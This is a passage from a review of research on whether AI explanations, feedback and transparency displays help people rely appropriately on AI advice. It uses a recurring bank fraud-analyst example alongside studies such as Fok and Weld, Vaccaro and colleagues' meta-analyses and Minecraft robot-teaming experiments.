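Later experiments on appropriate reliance have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis list both feature-based and example-based explanations as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results for cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept the advice.

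### Seven types of explanation

A different type of explanation might have worked better. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types, including counterfactuals, decision trees and similar past cases, with no explanation. Each of their 286 participants saw only one type. Participants read short descriptions of imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions, such as what a person would probably do next. A simulated agent suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on 5 of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote all the explanations, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

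Participants then rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a total between 30 and 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177, the highest score and significantly above the 158 for no explanation. Plain probability scores averaged 145. However, the researchers found no significant differences between the types in accuracy, completion time or how often people followed the agent. Although participants rated probability scores lowest, Bansal and colleagues could not improve on confidence scores with any explanation they tried.

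Silva and colleagues conclude that people follow the agent about equally often with every type of explanation, but the experiment was too small to support this. With around 36 people per condition, it had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two types, and correcting for the many comparisons would lower that chance. The researchers also told participants that a new agent was answering each question, so nobody could use the explanations to learn how a particular agent behaved, which is one of the main ways explanations are supposed to help. No real model produced the answers, so the experiment tested ways of presenting explanations and provides little evidence about the methods that compute them.

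### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld, who both worked on Bansal and colleagues' experiments, offer a reason for the many disappointing results. Their paper *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

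If an AI says only that a maze has a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws the path, the person can check in seconds that the path crosses no walls. An AI that answers a question about Einstein's birthplace can likewise highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that says he was born in Ulm. But highlighting works much less well for film reviews. An AI that wrongly calls a review positive may highlight real praise from the opening and miss the reviewer's disappointed conclusion, so the reader still has to read the whole review.

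At the bank, "new phone +0.41" shows the analyst what influenced the AI but does not show that the payment is fraudulent. If the explanation were that the customer had reported the phone stolen, she could look up the report.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed people to check the AI's answer in five tasks, including maze solving and questions about Wikipedia articles. In all five, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone. They judged that the explanation did not allow this in 21 others, including the food, apartment and kitchen experiments and one on fraud detection, and the team never beat both in those tasks. In the remaining three, which were Bansal and colleagues' two kinds of task and one on image classification, the teams beat both, but they also did so without explanations.

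This pattern is striking, but it may be partly circular. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, and they say that checking is a matter of degree. Their table omits the experiment in which people identified trees from a leaf and did better than the classifier when they saw explanations. That result could count for or against their view, depending on whether one thinks the explanations let people check the species. A stronger test would have independent judges rate how far each explanation allows checking before anyone runs the experiment.

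They suggest such a test. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI says which one is nearest. They predict that drawing the path to that exit won't help, because the person still has to find the paths to the other two to compare them. Drawing the shortest path to each of the three exits should help. Even in the simple maze, a drawn path can only confirm that a solution exists. If the path runs through a wall, the maze may still have another solution.

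For many real decisions, people can't use an explanation to check whether the AI's advice is correct. No explanation can confirm, for example, that a defendant will be arrested again next year. An obviously bad reason, such as a mark outside the lungs on a chest scan, can warn a doctor that something is wrong. But the AI may still be right even if its reason is bad, or wrong even if its reason is plausible. A doctor who rejects the advice also has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

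If Fok and Weld are right, how faithfully an explanation reflects the AI's reasoning matters less for a single decision than most XAI research assumes. For example, a path through a maze is equally useful whether or not the AI found the exit that way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help people learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses over time, which matters more in a team that works together for months.

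A more recent result fits their argument. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who more often used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying less on the AI, while those who more often used its explanations reported relying on it more (a correlation of 0.26). But these are only associations, and people who rely less on an AI don't necessarily judge its advice better.

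### How much could an ideal user gain?

Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose two loan applications are identical and an AI recommends approving both, but only one borrower repays. By the usual definition, the bank was right to follow the AI only for the borrower who repaid, even though it could not tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what was known at the time.

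Guo and colleagues turn a similar idea into a measurement. They imagine an ideal user who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right. In an invented example, the origin of a payment is the only clue to whether the AI or the analyst is right.

| | Payments | AI right | Analyst right | Disagreements |
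|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 50 | 48 | 36 | 14 |
| Foreign | 50 | 34 | 40 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 76 | 28 |

The baseline R₀ is 82, the score of the AI or the analyst alone, whichever is higher. The ideal user follows the AI on domestic payments and the analyst on foreign ones, for a score R of 48 + 40 = 88. Combining the two can therefore add at most 6 points.

Now suppose the analyst follows the AI on half the disagreements, but picks them at random. She will average 79. She relies on the AI exactly as often as the ideal user, but in the wrong cases. To separate these two problems, Guo and colleagues calculate Rₘ, the ideal user's score when forced to follow the AI as often as the real person does. If B is the real person's score, then

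reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Here Rₘ is also 88, so the reliance loss is 0 and the discrimination loss is (88 − 79) / 6 = 1.5. If she followed the AI every time they disagreed, both she and an ideal user forced to do the same would score 82, so the reliance loss would be 1 and the discrimination loss 0.

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's version of the hotel review task, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little from their answers. When a team fails to beat the AI on such a task, researchers learn almost nothing about the explanations, because no explanation could have put the team far ahead of the AI. An explanation could still have brought the team's score closer to the AI's.

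Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment had much more room for improvement, so the task does not explain its null result. Participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on. Making people more sceptical overall would therefore have helped very little, and Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show when the AI is likely to be wrong.

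These estimates probably overstate the room for improvement. The main analysis assumes an ideal user who has learned from the experiment's own data which answer was right in each case, which no real user could know. Guo and colleagues report that their conclusions held with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together.

An explanation computed only from the case and the recommendation cannot help an ideal user, who has already extracted everything useful from both. It can help real people by saving them work or drawing their attention to something they missed. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) therefore separate three quantities: the best score anyone could achieve with the explanation, the part of its potential value that people don't already capture without it, and the improvement it actually causes.

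If an experiment finds that an explanation did not improve decisions, the interpretation depends on how much the explanation could have added to what the person was already using. Suppose an explanation states that a payment is foreign, but the analyst can already see this and takes full account of it. The explanation adds nothing, so the result does not show that she would ignore a better one. If the explanation contained a pattern she had been missing and her decisions still did not improve, researchers would have reason to look at how it was presented or whether she read it.

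### When a generative AI makes mistakes

In most of these experiments, the AI chose from a short list of answers and people could accept or reject its choice. People who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, often have to decide whether to rely on it before they see any output. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision but did not test explanations.

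In one study, 577 participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. A higher bid meant they were more willing to rely on the tool.

People who had seen more errors bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. Average bids were not significantly different after failures on simple diagrams (23 cents) and complex ones (25 cents). The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable.

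Each use of the tool would be worth 45 cents on average if it continued to succeed nine times in ten, and 25 cents if it succeeded five times in ten. But people who had seen the higher success rate bid only 6 cents more than those who had seen the lower one, rather than 20 cents more. By this measure, people who had seen the most reliable tool undervalued it the most. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted their ability to get a good diagram from it. Others may have been unwilling to gamble.

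## Do short experiments without feedback understate the value of explanations?

Advice experiments have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help, so some researchers have turned to meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to measure how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

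People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might shift their attention elsewhere.

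### Two baselines, two answers

The two averages come from the same experiments, and both can be true. Two tasks in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023) show how.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Compared with the person | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
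| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

In the hotel review task, the AI helped people a lot, but the AI alone would have done even better. In the bird task, people alone did better than the AI, and the team beat both. The same pattern held across the meta-analysis, where teams did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own answer.

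If the law requires a person to approve every frozen account, the bank mainly needs to know whether its analysts do better with the AI than without it. If the AI could legally decide alone, the bank needs a stricter comparison, between analysts using the AI and whichever does better alone, the analysts or the AI. Published studies may also overstate gains over people alone, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish such gains. They found no such signs for the stricter comparison.

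Both averages combine experiments with very different results. For the stricter comparison, the I² statistic was 97.7%, which means that an estimated 97.7% of the variation in results came from real differences in the tasks, people, AI systems or experimental methods, rather than from sampling error. The interval from −0.39 to −0.07 describes only the average, and a new experiment could easily give a result far outside it. Vaccaro and colleagues thought the effect of explanations might depend on other features of an experiment, such as the type of AI, but had too few experiments to check.

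The same researchers have since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched for experiments and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The average effects were similar to the earlier ones, at 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of people alone and AI alone, although only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory because they tested many features separately without correcting for the number of tests. An explanation that merely persuaded people to follow an AI more accurate than they were would also produce such a gain.

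### What feedback could add

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what chance participants had to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out which answers were correct. The median number of trials was 30. Only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback, and three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. A separate survey by Lai and colleagues found feedback in 6 of 124 studies.

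Berger and colleagues then compared conditions with and without feedback. The table shows the average g for each group, measured against the better of the person or the AI working alone, with 95% credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals).

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

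When explanations were provided, feedback was associated with an improvement of about 0.60 (0 to 0.94), but there was no good evidence that feedback mattered without them. Of the 172 effect sizes from conditions with explanations, 148 came from conditions without feedback. If explanations and feedback do work together, the 2024 meta-analysis could have missed it because so few experiments had both.

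The reason Berger and colleagues propose is that feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is, and explanations let them link that reliability to the reasons the AI gives. Suppose the fraud model flags 40 payments. For 20 of them, the main reason is a new phone, and 8 of these are frauds. For the other 20, the main reason is an unusual recipient, and 18 are frauds. An analyst who accepts every flag is right 26 times. If she gets feedback but no explanations, she learns that most flags are correct but can't tell which ones are likely to be wrong, so she still scores 26. With both, she can learn to overrule the "new phone" flags, which makes her right about 12 legitimate payments and 18 frauds, or 30 in total.

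With explanations but no feedback, she has to go by which reason sounds more convincing. If she believes the reason about the new phone and doubts the one about the recipient, she will be right only 8 + 2 = 10 times. This might be why teams with explanations and no feedback did so poorly. But their −0.31 is relative to the better partner alone. Teams without explanations averaged −0.14, and the two intervals overlap heavily, so the table doesn't show that explanations made teams perform worse.

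The benefit also takes time to appear. If the analyst needs 20 flags to notice the pattern, she gets 13 of the first 20 right and 15 of the next 20, or 28 of 40. An experiment that reports only her average would show a gain of 5 percentage points over accepting everything, although by the end she is 10 points better. In this case, the learning that causes carry-over between rounds is the benefit researchers want to measure.

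A pattern this obvious is also unusually easy to learn. If one kind of flag were right 80% of the time and the other 70%, it would take about 300 flags of each kind to detect the difference reliably. People in a 30-trial experiment would have almost no chance of noticing it, with or without feedback.

Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants descriptions of the AI's behaviour, such as its accuracy on a certain type of case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* reports that the benefit was delayed in the hotel-review task. People with and without the descriptions started at similar accuracy, but those who had them became more accurate over time, gaining about 0.6 percentage points per round. In the bird task, the descriptions helped from the start.

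### How strong is the evidence?

The positive result for explanations with feedback is based on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues list only four papers that combined explanations with feedback, so the 24 effect sizes are far from independent. In one of these papers, by Bansal and colleagues, human-AI teams outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone, but by about as much with confidence scores alone as with explanations. Its results raise the average for explanations with feedback, even though the teams' gains can't be attributed to the explanations.

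None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so any other difference between the papers could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues tried to rule this out by adding each feature from the 2024 meta-analysis to their model, one at a time. The estimated effect of feedback kept the same direction in all 12 models. This is reassuring, but with so few papers, several features may differ together, and adding them one at a time cannot separate their effects. The researchers call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

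One such experiment appeared too late for the meta-analysis. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two runs of it, with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing the AI's. The AI, an XGBoost model that combines many decision trees, was about 79% accurate. Participants saw no explanation, a chart of the features that influenced the model's predictions overall, or a chart of those that influenced its prediction for that couple. In each condition, some participants learned after each revised estimate whether the couple had matched.

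The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's estimate, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

Feedback increased the weight of advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both runs. It made people's estimates more accurate in the first run, but not significantly so in the second. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either run, and feedback did not make them more useful, contrary to what the re-analysis would predict.

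Feedback may have helped so little because people overreacted to it. The share of estimates that went past the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When following the AI had taken people further from the truth, they trusted it less on the next couples and often went against it. But a single outcome can make a good estimate look bad. If the AI correctly gives couples a 70% chance of matching, about three in ten of them still won't match.

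The experiment was also a poor test of the mechanism Berger and colleagues propose. Only ten couples counted towards the results, and an AI that is 79% accurate would be wrong on about two of them. Two errors are too few for anyone to learn which explanations accompany errors. Ahn and colleagues have good evidence that feedback doesn't make explanations useful within a few minutes, but the effect could still appear over hundreds of cases.

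### Feedback is neither always enough nor always necessary

Feedback may not be enough to help people predict an AI if its explanations are partly wrong. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions in 20 training trials, with feedback after each prediction. One group got fully correct explanations, while the other groups got explanations that were 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The group with fully correct explanations predicted better than chance by the seventh trial. None of the other groups clearly beat chance during training, even though they got the same feedback. The feedback was about the AI's decisions, so the experiment tested whether people understood the AI, not whether they knew when to follow it.

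People can also learn from explanations without feedback. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) measured incidental learning, or what people pick up while doing a task. In an experiment with 221 people, those who got only AI explanations learned about as much as those who got feedback with an explanation, and more than those who got minimal feedback. A repeat of the experiment with 270 people gave the same result. Learning more about nutrition or fraud could help someone catch an AI's mistakes, but it is different from learning where that AI tends to fail.

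The case for feedback is stronger for that second kind of learning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser over repeated conversations. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only if they found out the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The advisers argued for their answers in conversation, so these results may not apply to a chart of feature importance.

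### More sessions

Longer experiments give people more to learn from, but few have been run. Of the 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues coded, 332 came from single-session studies, and all 370 came from laboratory or online experiments.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items were real, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve people's ability to spot it themselves. Only 67 people finished the study and gave reliable data, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, repeated contact with an AI that gives reasons evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn from it.

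*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes work by Riedl and Bogert, who tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that whether the players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with it. The same paper cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI more over time, even though they knew it was imperfect. Growing trust is therefore poor evidence that people have learned when an AI is right.

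### When feedback comes late or never

In these experiments, feedback usually came straight after each answer. At the bank, an analyst may learn of a fraud only weeks later, after the customer reads a statement. By then she has judged thousands of other payments and probably can't recall the explanation for this one. If several systems advised her, she also has to work out which one was wrong. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examined this situation in a game with several AI advisers and reports that people's judgements about who had made the mistake were biased.

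An analyst never learns some outcomes, and her own decisions can affect which ones. If she lets a flagged payment through, she will eventually learn whether it was fraudulent, but if she blocks it, she may never know whether the flag was wrong unless the customer complains. An analyst who finds the explanation "new phone" convincing will block those payments and so miss the evidence that most of them were harmless. Similarly, a judge who detains a defendant on an algorithm's advice cannot find out whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

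For work like this, a short experiment without feedback may not understate the value of explanations, because the analysts don't get feedback either. It is more likely to do so in jobs where the answer soon becomes clear, such as when a programmer runs code an AI suggested. Berger and colleagues accept that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

The bank could supply the missing feedback in training by having analysts review old payments with the model's explanations and showing them the correct answer after each one. Researchers would then have to test the analysts without feedback, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* did in its 20 final trials, to see whether they retain what they learned. The bank could also calculate from its records how often each kind of flag is right and tell the analysts, much as Cabrera and colleagues did with their descriptions. Analysts would then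 not have to discover the pattern on their own, but the bank would have to update these figures whenever it retrained the model.

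## How much detail should an explanation give?

An analyst working with the bank's account-freezing agent has little time to read explanations. The bank could show her a status phrase such as "checking the recipient", or the full rule the agent follows. These explanations differ in abstraction level, which is how much they summarise the AI's decision process. The phrase is more abstract because it leaves out everything that led to the action.

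### Levels of awareness

Research on how much detail an explanation should give draws heavily on the idea of situation awareness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition. At level 1, a person perceives what is around them, at level 2 they understand what it means, and at level 3 they can project what will happen in the near future. Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how much of this information people can take in.

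In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) turned Endsley's levels into a guide to what an AI should reveal. They wrote the guide for the US Army Research Laboratory with military robots in mind, but it also fits the bank's agent.

| Level | What the person knows | What the agent reveals | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | What is happening | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | "Checking the recipient" |
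| 2. Comprehension | What it means | Its reasoning and constraints | "The recipient's account is one day old" |
| 3. Projection | What will happen next | Predicted results, with their likelihood and uncertainty | "80% likely to freeze the account" |

Endsley's levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues do not think a display always needs all three kinds of information. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. They also warn that a fuller display takes more effort to read, and they don't expect it always to raise trust, because trust should fall if the display reveals that the agent is unreliable.

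The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is a widely used test of awareness. Researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screen and ask factual questions. The analyst might have to say which account the agent is working on (level 1), whether it considers an account's age (level 2), and what it will do next if the recipient is new (level 3). The questions have right answers, so she can't score well just by feeling informed.

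*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) compared the findings of 14 earlier reviews and found that SAGAT was among the best-validated measures, but raised concerns about its usability. SAGAT's interruptions can change the performance that researchers want to study, and blanking the screen makes it partly a memory test. An analyst who can look up the agent's current action at any time has little reason to memorise it, so she may score low even if she was well informed while the screen was on.

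*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. But skill may improve both, so the association doesn't show that a display that raises awareness will also improve performance.

### Watching a robot at work

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) contains two Minecraft experiments. The first tested whether explanations improve awareness, and the second whether they make a team faster. In both, a person and a robot work together on a house with 89 parts. The robot chops wood, mines stone and makes tools, but only the person can build. They share materials through a chest, and part of the person's screen always shows the game from the robot's point of view.

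The researchers wrote the robot's behaviour by hand instead of using a learned model. They used small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes. One tree inferred what the person was doing, and a second used that inference to choose the robot's next action. The second tree had five versions, for different stages of the building work.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play in each of three conditions, in random order. They saw no explanation in one condition, short phrases giving the robot's current action and its inference about the person in another, and the decision trees with the current path highlighted in the third. The game stopped every two minutes for SAGAT questions, three for each level of awareness.

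At level 1, participants answered questions such as how much wood was in the chest. At level 2, they had to say whether the robot could craft an axe under its current strategy, or whether it took account of what the person was doing. At level 3, they predicted the robot's next action, or chose what they would do to make it chop wood.

| Awareness | Status phrases, compared with no explanation | Decision trees, compared with no explanation |
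|---|---|---|
| Perception | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.05) |

The trees also produced better comprehension than the phrases did. For projection, which means predicting what the robot will do, the researchers did not report a significant difference between the two. They have evidence that people predict the robot better with trees than with no explanation, but much less evidence that they predict it better with trees than with phrases.

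Participants could already see what the robot was doing, which is probably why the phrases did not improve perception. The phrases did improve comprehension, even though the robot's current action is level 1 information in Chen and colleagues' model. Someone who watches the phrases change for ten minutes sees which actions the robot takes, and some of the comprehension questions were about those actions. So the level of the information on a display doesn't reliably predict which level of awareness it will improve.

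A strength of the design is that the trees on the screen were the ones that controlled the robot, so an inaccurate explanation could not be the reason people failed to predict it. Each tree was exact for its own stage, but a separate rule, based on the available materials and the progress of the house, decided when the robot moved on to the next tree. The trees did not show this rule, so people could not use them to tell when the robot's behaviour was about to change.

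### Building beside it

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 played the game themselves. They completed a tutorial, built the house alone, and then built it three more times with the robot, once in each explanation condition. The researchers measured how long each team took. To test how much of the robot's decision process to explain, they showed half the participants explanations of only its choice of action, while the other half also saw its inference about what the participant was doing.

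The researchers found two clusters in how long people had taken to build the house alone, and called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with status phrases than with trees or no explanation, and the trees gave them no benefit. Experts took significantly longer with explanations than without them. They also took longer if they were in the group that saw the robot's inference about them as well as its choice of action.

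Participants nevertheless rated the robot with the trees as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. Experts and novices showed the same pattern of ratings, so the experts seem to have liked a display that slowed them down. Similar gaps between ratings and performance appeared in the food and chess experiments.

The researchers attribute the novices' results with the trees to information overload, and suggest that explanations distracted the experts from work they already knew how to do. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the researchers inferred them from the building times. Participants also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels, and their answers did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. With 30 people, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but it provides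 no direct evidence of overload.

It also did not measure awareness. The researchers left out SAGAT because its interruptions would have disrupted the building task, and they assumed that each display would produce the same awareness as in the first experiment. But the people in the first experiment only had to watch, and a player who is laying planks may hardly look at a decision tree. The trees may have failed to help novices because the novices never read them, or because they understood them but gained nothing they could use. The bank would make the display easier to read in the first case and change what it explains in the second.

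The division into experts and novices also calls for caution. The researchers chose it after collecting the data and reported separate tests for each group, so the difference between the groups is unconfirmed. The labels also exaggerate the contrast, since the novices had met the 20-hour minimum too. The explanations cannot have affected who belonged to which group, because everyone built the house alone before seeing any. The comparison between amounts of explanation is weaker still, because it split the 17 experts into two separate groups.

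Participants believed they were working with three different robots, although all three had the same program. This may have reduced carry-over, but it could also have affected the ratings. Participants may have taken a detailed display as a sign of a more advanced machine, and they would have had little reason to call the robot more intelligent if they had known that only the display had changed.

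The conditions differed in training as well as in what was on the screen. Before each round, participants watched a video of about 30 seconds on what they would see. If the round had explanations, they then read a written tutorial, and the tutorial for the trees included questions to check that they could read a decision tree.

### When reading costs more than it saves

Reading time could explain the building times without any overload. Suppose a person needs r seconds to read a display, and there is a probability p that it changes what they do next. If each change saves s seconds, then on average

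time saved per look = p × s − r

Novices probably have more to gain because they are more likely to fetch something the robot is already bringing. The table uses invented figures, in which each useful change saves 20 seconds.

| | Reading time | Chance it changes what the person does | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, status phrase | 1 second | 10% | 1 second |
| Novice, tree | 5 seconds | 25% | 0 seconds |
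| Expert, status phrase | 1 second | 3% | −0.4 seconds |
| Expert, tree | 5 seconds | 10% | −3 seconds |

These figures give the same pattern as the experiment, even though the tree is more informative than the phrase for everyone. The real values are unknown because the researchers did not report how often or how long people looked at the displays.

If this account is right, the best level of detail should change with practice. A person who has memorised a tree with four outcomes no longer needs five seconds to read it. In the Minecraft experiment, however, the robot's tree changed several times during each build, and participants built only three houses with the robot. An analyst who works with the same agent for a year has much more time to learn its rules, so the experiment may understate how useful a full rule would be to her. The bank could teach her the rule before she starts and then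 show only the status phrase on her live screen.

### More detail for people who supervise robots

Studies of military robots have often favoured fuller displays. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes three American research programmes based on Chen and colleagues' model. In one experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017), participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four displays. The first showed basic information, the second added the robot's main reason for acting, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

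Adding the predictions helped people predict what the robot would do, as expected from the model. It also helped them understand why the robot was acting as it did, even though the previous display already showed the reasons. For example, a prediction that the robot will run short of fuel may help someone see why it has chosen a shorter route. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve awareness further, and reported workload did not differ between the displays.

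In another programme, an AI proposed plans for several unmanned vehicles and college students decided which to use. Mercado and colleagues (2016) found that students were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when the display showed the plan along with the AI's reasons and predictions, including its uncertainty. They took no longer to decide. In a follow-up, Stowers and colleagues tested uncertainty separately and again found the best performance with the fullest display, but this time students took longer. The researchers had also moved the added information to a separate panel below the map, which may have contributed to the delay.

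These results don't contradict the Minecraft experiment. The students only had to judge the plan, so reading about it was part of their work, whereas Minecraft players lost building time whenever they read. The squad experiment was closer to Minecraft because participants had a second task, but those participants did not have to coordinate their own actions with the robot's.

The remaining research programme found that adding a single detail to an explanation could do harm. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied complacency, meaning here the acceptance of an AI's suggestions without enough scrutiny. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from an agent called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One version of RoboLeader gave only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also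 gave the age of the information, such as one hour.

In the first of two experiments, giving the reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of routes. Adding the age of the information made results about as poor as giving no reason. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions. The age may have been hard to interpret, because a report of fog from an hour ago could mean that the fog is still there or has cleared, and people had to work out which while doing several other tasks.

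In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes instead of only the original one. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency did worse with the reasons, while the others were less affected. When people can already see information about both routes, a reason may add little and may lead some of them to stop comparing the routes. The right amount of detail therefore depends partly on what other information is on the screen.

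### Two displays at the same level

*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) describes a larger experiment, with 180 people recruited online. They defended cities in a game by shooting down missiles, 30% of which were not heading for a city. An agent that made the right decision 80% of the time could move the crosshair for them, and they could take control whenever they liked.

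The researchers designed six displays, two for each level of Chen and colleagues' model, and gave each display to a separate group of 30. Each person played without help, with the agent, with the display, and with both. The performance score, called F1, combines recall, the share of threatening missiles that the person hit, with precision, the share of their hits that were on threatening missiles:

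F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows how F1 changed from the session without help to the session with only the display, and how strongly people agreed with "I can trust the agent" on a seven-point scale.

| Level | What the display showed | Change in F1 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red triangles on threats, green shapes on other missiles | −0.04 | 3.25 |
| 1 | Numbers giving the order of priority | +0.05 | 3.72 |
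| 2 | Red squares, larger for higher priorities | +0.04 | 4.27 |
| 2 | Each missile's predicted path | +0.04 | 4.75 |
| 3 | The order in which the agent planned to aim | −0.08 | 4.05 |
| 3 | A graph of the team's performance | +0.01 | 4.30 |

Scores were higher with the priority numbers but lower with the other level 1 display, so only the priority numbers support Daronnat and colleagues' conclusion that level 1 explanations led to better performance. The simple average of the two displays is +0.005, compared with +0.04 at level 2 and −0.035 at level 3. Displays at the same level could differ by 0.09, more than the gap between any two of these averages. Everyone played the session without help first, so some of the gains may come from practice, though this should affect all six groups about equally.

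The numbers and the red squares showed much the same information about the agent's order of priority, though the researchers placed them at different levels of information. The numbers raised precision by 0.05 and the squares by 0.01, a significant difference. People can read "1" and "2" at a glance but have to compare squares by size, which may be harder when the squares are moving. If the level of information mattered most, the effects of two displays with such similar content shouldn't differ this much.

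The researchers also divided the displays into those that guide people to a choice and those that inform their own decisions. In their discussion, they first favour the guiding displays and later the informative ones. The F1 scores support the informative displays, which averaged +0.03, compared with −0.03 for the guiding ones. But the division is debatable, because the researchers classed the priority numbers as informative even though these numbers show which missile to shoot first.

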